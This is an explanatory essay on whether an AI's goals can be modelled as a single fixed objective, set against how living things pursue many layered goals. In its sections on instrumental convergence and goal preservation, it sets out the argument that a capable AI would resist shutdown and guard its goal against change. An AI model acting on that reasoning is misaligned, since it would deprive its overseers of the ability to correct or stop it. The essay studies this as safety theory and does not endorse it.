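# Can an AI system's goals be treated as simple objectives? The argument from biological goals

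## What is meant by a goal, and the five claims in dispute

A goal is something that a person, animal or machine acts to bring about. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often suppose that a future system has one goal, then ask what it would do to achieve that goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the deliberately odd examples of AIs whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi for ever, or fill the future with paperclips. Critics answer that no known mind is like that. Animals and people want many things at once, their wants conflict, and it is far from clear that anyone could replace those wants with others. The dispute affects whether conclusions about single-goal agents apply to real systems, and whether animal minds are a good guide to machines.

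Some of this disagreement is about facts. Some of it comes from the word "goal", which people apply to very different things.

### Preference, utility, reward

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it senses. It has a preference if it would pick one option over another. Francis Heylighen defines values in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) as "systematic preferences", meaning standards by which someone consistently judges some options better than others.

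If an agent's preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can summarise them. This is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that an observer can describe the agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. For an action *a*, with possible outcomes *o*, the expected number is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. Suppose someone's utilities are 6 for an afternoon at home, 10 for a sunny picnic and 0 for a wet one. That person will go out only if the chance of sun is better than 60 per cent. Nobody thinks the number 6 sits anywhere in the person's head. The function is part of the observer's description, although a programmer could also build one into a machine.

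Reward is different from a goal. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, reward is the signal that strengthens or weakens the behaviour leading up to it. A dog that learned to sit for biscuits may later sit because it wants a biscuit, because it wants its owner's approval, or just out of habit, and we can't tell which just from how it was trained. A language model, a neural network that produces text, is similar. Developers often use human ratings of its answers as a reward during training. After that, as Heylighen points out, the model's weights stay frozen while people use it. Whatever the model then tends to pursue is an effect of past reward, but it need not be reward itself.

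Bostrom separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for most people, who do it to avoid trouble. Bostrom remarks that one would not normally say they have a "drive" to do it.

The simplest thing people call a goal is a set point, the value that a feedback mechanism keeps some quantity close to, such as 20 degrees on a thermostat.

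### A thermostat, a bacterium and a dieter

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) was willing to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and it works to a limited extent on thermostats. But Dennett also noted that the thermostat's desire has very little content. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other sensors and outputs, so nothing in the device is about warmth in particular.

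Dennett also raised a worse difficulty. One can predict a lectern perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay where it is, and if that counts, everything has goals. Dennett replied that the lectern story yields no prediction the observer did not already have, whereas with people, animals and computers the stance is often the only practical way to predict their behavior. On this view, anyone is free to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Dennett also described how a thermostat could come to deserve a richer description. As it gained a way to see shivering occupants, some information about geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, until its inner states could hardly be about anything except heating that room.

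*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that a thermostat lacks even "functional agency", a modest kind of autonomy in finding means to a given end, because it cannot adapt when the link between its actions and their outcomes changes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure of the system itself. This is close to Dennett's view, except that he counts the success of the fit as a fact about the world. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, however, proposes intervention tests to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises one.

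With a swimming bacterium there is much more to explain, and the obvious answer (it wants food) turns out to be slightly wrong. *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It is too small to sense a chemical gradient directly, so it compares concentrations over time, with a memory of about four seconds. Bains, Baggaley and Croze (2025), in *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments*, model the rate of tumbling as

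λ(*t*) = λ₀ e^(−Δ(*t*)), with Δ(*t*) = ∫ *c*(*t*′) R(*t* − *t*′) d*t*′

Here λ₀ is the ordinary tumbling rate, *c* is the concentration around the cell, the integral runs over past moments *t*′, and R sets how much each moment counts. In this model, the latest two seconds count positively and the two seconds before them count negatively. If the concentration has been rising, Δ is positive, so the cell tumbles less often and its run lasts longer. But the weights in R sum to zero, so any constant concentration, high or low, gives Δ = 0. The cell therefore responds to changes in food concentration and does not aim for a particular level.

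The bacterium does have a set point, but it is for something inside the cell, the activity of its receptors. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* describes a slower feedback loop that returns this activity almost exactly to its earlier level after a sudden change in the chemical signal.

The steering also doesn't track nourishment reliably. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* summarises experiments from 1969 in which Adler found that bacteria swim towards some chemicals they cannot metabolise and ignore others that they metabolise extensively. The paper calls the case for steering without metabolism only "seemingly compelling", and models an alternative. When the concentration is falling everywhere, the cell can also register the slope it is climbing as shallower than it is. "It seeks food" is a decent summary of what the bacterium does in ordinary conditions,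 but it doesn't describe the mechanism well.

A person on a diet can imagine a future outcome, which the thermostat cannot do and the bacterium almost certainly cannot. Heylighen uses "goal" in this narrower sense, for an outcome that someone conceives, has not attained, and judges valuable and reachable. "Lose five kilos by June" is usually a means to something else, such as better health or fitting into an old suit, even though it may look like a set point. The dieter may drop it on learning that weight was never the problem. The same person also wants cake, and whether they keep to the diet may depend on whether there is cake in the room.

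The dieter's own words are also an imperfect guide to the goal. Dennett imagines a diner who orders baked beans and whose waiter asks how many. People often have to make a desire more exact than it was to put it into words, as the dieter probably did with "five kilos by June". Dennett thinks that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly which desires they have.

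### Training, instructions and effects

A system's "goal" can mean what selection or training favoured, what the system represents internally, what someone has told it to do, or what its behaviour tends to bring about, and these can all differ.

Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced, but it left them largely with a set of tastes and aversions. Bitterness makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it, so taste works as a stand-in for selection (a "vicarious selector", in the psychologist Donald Campbell's term). Heylighen notes that such stand-ins sometimes fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Suppose a person with a sweet tooth lives where sugar is cheap. Selection favoured reproduction, but the person craves sweetness. Their dentist has advised them to eat less sugar, and eating it tends to cause tooth decay. Tooth decay is not the person's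 goal, though an observer who looked only at effects might think it was.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to study several of these together in a language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, a text version of a grid maze and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In one version the maze had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of 100 runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another version there were two equally short routes, one with a key on it, and the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs of this version, against 76 per cent without a key, which is too small a gap to mean much with about a hundred runs of each.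 The researchers guess that the instruction competed with an association from training, since in games a key usually means progress, but they did not test this.

They also used probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to recover a rough map of the maze from the model. The probes identified the true goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but also wrongly marked neighbouring squares. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this rough map. So a good share of the model's failures look like mistakes about where things were, and are weak evidence against its having the goal. It is less certain that the model uses this map to choose its moves, because they changed only when the researchers altered its activity in every layer at once, not in single layers.

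Other work defines the goal as whatever the model is instructed to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it is given, and finds that most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not use them fully. A low score does not show whether the model had some other goal or none.

### Five separate claims

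To treat an agent's goal as a simple objective is to make up to five claims about it:

- Single: one ranking covers all of the agent's choices.
- Simple: the goal is short to state.
- Fixed: it does not change.
- Separable: someone could alter it and leave the rest of the mind as it was.
- Intrinsic: it belongs to the agent, and is not merely something that others have assigned or read in.

The five claims are independent. A thermostat's set point, for example, is single, simple and separable but not fixed, because anyone can turn the dial. The claims are easy to accept or reject together because an imaginary paperclip maximiser usually fits the first four and arguably the fifth.

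A single goal can be very complicated. Imagine an agent that follows a ranking of every way that life in a city could go, including its music, friendships and bus timetable, where the ranking can't be stated more briefly than by listing it in full. The agent has one goal, but nobody could write it down. A system can also have several simple goals without ranking them. In a greenhouse, for example, separate controllers may hold temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide at fixed set points. Each goal takes a line to state, but if heating dries the air, the system has no ranking of warmth against moisture, though an observer might be able to construct one from what the controllers do. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whom Heylighen cites, thought that achieving a goal generally means keeping many connected variables within limits.

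The term "fixed" applies only to final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its instrumental goals routinely as it learns. A fixed goal may still be hard to separate from the rest of the agent. In *E. coli*, for example, the receptors that detect a chemical also trigger the response to it, so deleting a receptor to remove the attraction would also remove the ability to detect the chemical.

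Separability is also easy to confuse with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. That thesis is about which minds are possible. Two equally intelligent minds could have quite different goals even if nobody could replace either mind's goal without changing the rest of that mind.

### Three senses of "intrinsic"

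The fifth claim needs more care, because writers use "intrinsic" in at least three ways.

"Intrinsic" sometimes means wanted for its own sake. Bostrom uses it this way when he writes that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically" about food or reputation, though "final" would be less confusing. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that people conflate two contrasts. One is between final and instrumental goods. The other is between intrinsic goods, which are good because of their internal properties, and goods that depend on their relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) repeats Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Someone may value the pan for its own sake, but they do so because of the part it plays in their life. The encyclopedia still keeps the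 older usage, in deference to tradition. Its entry is about what is good rather than what an agent pursues, but "intrinsic" is ambiguous in the same way when applied to motives.

In another sense, a goal is intrinsic if it is located in the agent rather than existing only in an observer's description. Dennett's lectern lacks such a goal, and the maze experiment used probes to look for one.

In the third sense, a goal is one that the agent generates itself. Heylighen calls a system "autotelic" if it sets its own goals and "allotelic" if it works towards goals from outside. He classes people as autotelic and current AI as allotelic, and says that language models have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* similarly distinguishes autonomy in means from autonomy in ends.

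A chess program shows that these do not always occur together. Winning serves no further purpose within the program, and the aim may be written into its code, but the programmers chose it. The model in the maze had information about the goal square inside it, but the goal came from the prompt, and reaching the square may have been only a means of following instructions. Hunger is harder to classify because people want food for its own sake and the desire is certainly in them, but they did not choose it. Heylighen traces such values to the way living things continually produce and repair themselves. Someone could reply that evolution installed hunger much as training installs a model's preferences, so it is not obvious why only the animal's goal should count as its own.

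### The positions

Bostrom and others reason about a highly capable agent as one that pursues a fixed final goal, whatever that goal is. Heylighen and others who start from biology hold that living things follow many layered goals that no single number can sum up. Some critics go further and deny that a mind's goals can be separated from its knowledge, its body or its way of thinking. According to shard theory, an account of how training shapes motives, a trained network ends up with many learned tendencies, each active only in some situations. Others accept that a mind may start with mixed goals like these, but expect them to merge into one as it grows more capable.

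## The case for treating an agent as pursuing one fixed objective

The case for modelling a highly capable AI as an agent with one fixed objective combines arguments for different claims. Arguments about exploitation support the claim that one ranking covers all of the agent's choices. An argument about self-modification supports the claim that its goal stays fixed. The claim that the goal is simple has little support beyond a remark by Bostrom. The case usually starts with the orthogonality thesis, because if intelligence brought good judgment about goals, nobody would need to worry about a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

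### Almost any goal, at almost any level of intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and the orthogonality thesis concerns only that kind of ability.

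*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that planning ability is independent of what the plans are for. It imagines aliens credibly offering humanity a million dollars for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat and do whatever research helped. So the thinking involved in making paperclips well doesn't seem to depend on wanting them for their own sake. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example about tiny titanium cubes. A parent who has to sell cubes to feed a family won't stop because cubes are boring. If one mind can calculate how to make cubes for pay, another could have the same calculation connected directly to its actions.

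Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that such an agent exists among all possible designs, from a strong form, that the agent need not be any more convoluted or inefficient than its task requires. The strong form would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only by being too unintelligent to recognise that paperclips are pointless.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis but concedes that it "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't do much. Armstrong sets such goals aside and argues that anyone who rejects the rest of the thesis must believe there is some other goal that no efficient agent could have. They would also have to believe that a human society could not design an agent with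 that goal, even with a million years, vast resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy everyone if they failed, which seems a lot to believe. Armstrong also avoids assuming that an AI contains a separate utility function. If it did, the thesis would be trivial, since a programmer could swap one function for another. He points out that neural networks and humans are not built like that, and argues partly from the enormous range of things that humans have wanted.

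The orthogonality thesis implies that a paperclip maximiser is possible, not that one is likely. People often confuse the two, and the name "orthogonality" adds to the confusion because it sounds like a claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong expects real designers to use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not give an AI good goals. Someone could accept the thesis and still think that most AIs will have tolerable goals, since most developers want them to. Defenders reply that the thesis was never meant to show what is likely. They think it removes one reason for complacency, but that judging how likely bad goals are requires an account of how people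 will actually build these systems.

The defenders disagree about which goals are easiest to give an AI. Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI that calculates digits of pi than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal down, because pi can be defined in a line and nobody has a definition of human values. But developers now mostly shape neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve its score. According to *Orthogonality*, the preferences that this process instils most easily are complex, weird and unintended. If so, the paperclip maximiser is a poor picture of a trained system's goals, although a complex and weird goal could be just as dangerous. Heylighen attacks the orthogonality thesis itself, questioning whether goals can be separated from the rest of a mind.

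### The same means for different ends

If an AI could want almost anything, it might seem impossible to predict what it will do. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's answer. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal.
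- Goal-content integrity: an agent that still has the same goal later will keep working towards it.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better tools get more of what the agent wants out of the same materials.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

An agent can use a lot of resources even if its goal is small. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it could use more resources to check, then check again. Each check is less useful than the one before, but Bostrom thinks the agent would keep checking as long as doing so had no drawback for it and no other action had higher expected utility.

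Bostrom attaches other conditions too. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort if an agent's technology is primitive or if equally powerful rivals already hold those resources. More intelligence isn't always useful either. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made much the same argument earlier. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described drives towards self-protection, resources and self-improvement as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains self-protection with his favourite example, a chess-playing robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play after someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent that.

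The nephew's version assumes that the robot cares only about chess. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) challenges a theorem about when agents will interfere with their own off switch, on the ground that the theorem covers agents that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request gives an agent new information, and an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will care whether trying to avoid shutdown goes against an order that expresses them. Such an agent could still have a single goal, so having one goal doesn't by itself imply resisting shutdown; the chess robot resists because its goal leaves out human preferences.

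### Why an agent would protect its goal

Goal preservation is the main argument that a capable agent's final goal would stay fixed. In Arbital's example, Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered, is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he foresees that he would murder people after taking it, and he judges that future by his current values. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become a benefactor of humanity, since a benefactor would make fewer paperclips.

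*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, connects this to self-improvement. A system that can rewrite its own software has a strong reason to do so, because a better algorithm will help it from then on. But a careless rewrite could change its goal, and an agent that loves books might end up burning them. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves before making changes, to turn vague or implicit goals into an explicit utility function, and to guard that function closely. Bostrom considers goal preservation in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any particular copy as long as something with the same goal carries on.

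Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions to the claim that an agent will keep its goals fixed. An agent that others don't trust may struggle to make deals, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others inspect the change. It might make itself value revenge, to deter others from harming it. It might delete part of a complicated goal that takes up memory and will probably never matter. Omohundro calls these "odd cases", but bargaining seems fairly ordinary in a world with many AIs. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that highly competitive environments might drive AIs towards nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. They think this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom's version is only about which minds are possible, so the suggestion counts more against the claim that goals stay fixed.

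People are a more familiar exception. Someone who doesn't care much about children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom offers explanations consistent with the argument, such as that the person already wanted to become someone who cares in this way. He also suggests that people let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. This may be a bigger concession than it looks, because the argument applies to an agent that has a final goal, knows what it is, can foresee how a change would affect it, and judges the whole future by it. Gandhi with his pill meets all of these conditions. Applying the argument to a trained network assumes that the network meets them too.

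### From orderly preferences to a single function

The claim that one ranking covers all of an agent's choices has a more formal defence. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem uses four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
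- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, and will keep Y when the chance of Z is large enough.

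An agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value the agent can be described as maximising. The utilities come from the agent's choices. Suppose someone prefers a week in Lisbon to a week in Leeds, and prefers either to a week at work. We can give Lisbon a utility of 1 and work a utility of 0, then offer a gamble between the two and raise the chance of Lisbon until the person is indifferent between the gamble and a certain week in Leeds. If that happens at 70 per cent, Leeds has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but once it is made, the person's preferences determine all the other utilities.

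The theorem turns orderly preferences into a single function, but it gives no reason why an AI's preferences should be orderly. Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorem contains nothing about exploitation or wasted resources. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts from the question of why an AI would care that a formula is popular with academics. The usual answer is that an agent that breaks the axioms will sooner or later be exploited or waste resources.

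### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how an ordinary coffee drinker's preferences could form a cycle. Call a cup with one lump of sugar A, with two lumps B, and with three lumps C. The drinker can't taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste the same they would rather have less sugar, so they prefer A to B and B to C. They can taste a difference of two lumps and like sweeter coffee, so they prefer C to A.

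Suppose the drinker holds A and will pay 1 dollar for any swap to something they prefer. A trader offers C for A, and the drinker pays. The trader then offers B for C, and then A for B, and the drinker pays each time. After three swaps the drinker has the original cup and is 3 dollars poorer, and the trader can begin again.

A sensible drinker who knew what was coming would keep C after the first swap, because taking B would lead to buying back A. They would have paid 1 dollar for something they like better than A. But Gustafsson has a version that works even on people who think ahead. The trader announces three offers in advance. The drinker can pay 1 dollar now to keep A and end the dealing. If they refuse, they can swap A for B at no charge. If they refuse that too, they can swap A for C. The drinker reasons backwards. They would accept the last offer, because they prefer C to A. Refusing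 the second offer therefore means ending up with C, and since they prefer B to C, they would accept B. So refusing the first offer means ending up with B. They prefer A to B, even at the cost of a dollar, so they pay. They could have kept A for nothing by turning down all three offers.

Gustafsson argues that similar cases support completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only something that is "almost" a money pump. An agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed price to avoid a risk of something terrible, however small that risk becomes. This might be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

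Omohundro thinks these arguments apply especially strongly to AI. Competition between firms or species removes only the weaknesses that some rival is currently exploiting, whereas an AI that can examine and rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness. He expects it to remove them all, as long as that doesn't take too many resources, and, in the limit, to behave like the rational agent of economics.

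### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales grants that developers will put enormous effort into making AIs competent, and that this will probably make them less exploitable. But he thinks the expense will keep them from becoming completely unexploitable.

Company boards are one of his examples. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each person's preferences can be consistent, but a board of the three that decides by majority vote prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards vote this way even though companies face fierce competition. Presumably either nobody exploits this weakness much, or voting has advantages worth the risk.

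Bales also points out that an inconsistency harms an agent only if someone finds it, has the goods to exploit it through trade, and wants to do so. A would-be exploiter has easier methods, such as lying or making threats, which work just as well on an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Bostrom had already argued that an agent has little to lose from inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers or has a policy of not betting.

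Consistency also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable, and the effort of making preferences consistent could instead go into understanding the stock market, for example. There may be a subtler drawback when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor that is consistent because it prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to get A rather than C, which the original AI considers a worse outcome.

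These points are strong evidence against the claim that an advanced AI must maximise expected utility. They are much weaker evidence against a more modest claim, which Bales himself thinks reasonable, that pressure for competence pushes AIs towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, mostly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a real danger. A defender can reply that the modest claim is enough, because an AI whose inconsistencies show up only in bizarre sequences of trades would still look very much like an agent with one objective in the situations that matter.

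### Agents that decline to compare

Critics have attacked the completeness axiom hardest. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who might prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

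One money pump exploits gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent starts with the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may swap again and end up with the egg but a dollar poorer. Its preferences don't require either swap, though. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one turned down earlier. Under this policy, an agent that had given up the egg would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can see in advance which offers are coming, the policy protects it from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against a preference. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal choice rule with a similar purpose.

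Gustafsson would object that the egg is no longer available at the second choice, so having turned it down earlier is a sunk cost and should not count. This has some appeal as a claim about rationality, but the question here is what an AI would do. An AI that remembers what it turned down and acts accordingly loses nothing by doing so.

John Wentworth and David Lorell give a better reply in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better by closing them. They imagine having to share a pizza, with each able to veto any change of topping. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John blocks every swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks every swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

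Now suppose they sign a contract beforehand in which each gives up his veto. If this turns ten mushroom pizzas in a hundred into anchovy, and ten anchovy into pepperoni, they eat as much anchovy as before, ten fewer mushroom pizzas and ten more pepperoni, so both are better off. If offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni came twice as often, they could restore the balance by using a lottery with even odds to decide whether David gives up his veto. As a pair, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom, with no gaps. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps has a reason to bind or modify itself until one utility function describes it.

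The argument works only if both parties have similar beliefs about which offers will come and plan ahead when they sign the contract, even though, in the simplest version, they ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge these problems and suggest repairs. They also raise the awkward case of real markets, where traders have every incentive to make profitable contracts, yet most economists deny that a single utility function can summarise the market's preferences. They reply that either the economists are wrong or profitable contracts remain to be made. Another possibility is that arranging such contracts costs more than it yields, in which case an AI might leave some gaps in its preferences for the same reason.

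Defenders also reply that the escape policy may close the gaps in the agent's preferences anyway. Each time the agent turns something down, it rules out some later choices, so after a long history the agent could be hard to distinguish from one with complete preferences. A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's proposal just moves this process to the very start. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that wouldn't seem very dumb.

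The dispute matters in practice because some researchers want to deliberately leave gaps in an AI's preferences. They hope to make an AI that works well but neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats incomplete preferences as a requirement for safety. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable agent would have a reason to fill those gaps. Thornley's argument implies that the agent could keep them without being worse off, though it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

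### The modest version

A defender can give up the claim that an AI must satisfy the axioms and still keep the single objective as an idealisation. The defender is then in effect taking Dennett's intentional stance, describing an AI as maximising something in order to predict what a capable system will bring about. This description implies nothing about whether the system contains a utility function, a single goal or anything resembling a desire.

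Armstrong uses an informal test of this kind, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals. An observer who knows this can predict that the agent will make ice cream without knowing the recipe or how it will get the milk. Bostrom makes only this sort of prediction about a superintelligence. He expects it to pursue the shared means, but he does not expect anyone to foresee its particular actions, which might be too clever for people to think of.

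Any behaviour fits some utility function, so an observer can't predict what an agent will do without first guessing what sort of outcome it cares about. The predictions are only as good as that guess. If a chess robot values every game won, anywhere and at any time, then survival and more computers are clearly useful to it. If it cares only about winning its current game before the club closes at ten, it has much less use for either. Both robots have one fixed objective that can be stated briefly, but only the first is much like the robot that worries Omohundro.

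## How living things are driven by many layered goals

Natural selection favours inherited features that lead to more copies of themselves, but animals mostly don't pursue reproduction the way a paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. People, for example, use contraception, adopt other people's children and eat things that shorten their lives. The biological case against simple objectives starts from this mismatch. The next questions are what animals pursue instead and whether it adds up to a single objective.

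### What selection favours and what animals pursue

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, explain the mismatch by separating two timescales. Selection acts over many generations, as variants that reproduce more become common. What an animal does at any given moment depends only on the mechanisms it inherited and the situation it is in. Tooby and Cosmides therefore describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped ancestors or their relatives to reproduce.

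Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. She does it because she likes salty eggs, and fitness comes in only when we ask why people have such tastes. Tooby and Cosmides think it is a mistake to ask how Susan is increasing her fitness by salting her eggs. They would instead ask what mechanism, if any, gives people a taste for salt, and how well it matched people's need for salt and their chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, when early humans were evolving.

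Tooby and Cosmides accept that some inherited mechanisms work by seeking goals, but they expect those goals to be ones like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They think a goal like having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Taken literally, this claim seems too strong, since a person can decide to have as many children as possible. It is more plausible that nobody could choose every meal and every step by calculating its effect on how many descendants they will have.

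It is useful to describe a chess program as trying to win, even though it merely executes instructions. Describing animals as maximising their fitness by executing adaptations seems less apt, because of what happens in unfamiliar conditions. A good chess program will still look for a win in a position nobody has seen before, whereas people with a sweet tooth still want chocolate when it is cheap and they know it is bad for them. Read the Sequences points out that their taste buds suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit. By Armstrong's test of similar outcomes from different starting points, sweet food looks like one of our goals and reproductive success much less so.

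Features of the same organism share its reproductive fate, so what spreads one tends to spread the others. Tooby and Cosmides expect selection to favour traits that work together, though not perfectly, so an animal's drives are unlikely to be a random assortment. The mismatch between selection's criterion and animals' drives is good evidence that a process with one criterion can produce something that does not pursue it. It leaves open whether the resulting drives could still fit a single ranking.

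### From cell membranes to social norms

Campbell's theory of vicarious selectors describes how these drives accumulated. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, reduces the theory to three ideas. New variations arise blindly, and the environment eliminates the bad ones. What an organism has retained because it worked can then serve as a selector, letting the organism reject new trials before the environment does, as when an animal rejects a berry because it tastes bitter. Selectors can themselves vary and undergo selection, so they come to form a nested hierarchy.

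Learning by trial and error is a familiar case. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, quoted in the preface to a memorial issue of Evolution and Cognition (1997), explain that natural selection has shaped what feels rewarding or punishing so that learning normally favours useful behaviour. A child who touches a hot stove learns to avoid it, so this behaviour does not have to evolve through people dying.

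Heylighen traces the hierarchy down to the first living cells. A cell's membrane lets in some molecules and keeps out others, which already sorts substances into food and poison. A swimming bacterium changes direction when its surroundings get worse. Larger organisms have hormones that monitor water and energy, immune mechanisms that distinguish harmful substances from harmless ones, and pain, which makes an animal pull away from whatever is damaging it. An animal with enough foresight can see a thorny bush, imagine stepping into it, and go round before it gets hurt. People also have concepts, methods of reasoning and social norms, which help them avoid dangers that nobody can perceive directly.

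The layers accumulate because every selector is an imperfect stand-in for natural selection. Organisms that repeatedly make the same serious mistake die out, and evolution adds further selectors to correct the crude ones. The later selectors are usually more abstract and longer-term, but the old ones keep working, so a patient who has decided not to move during dental work still feels the urge to pull away.

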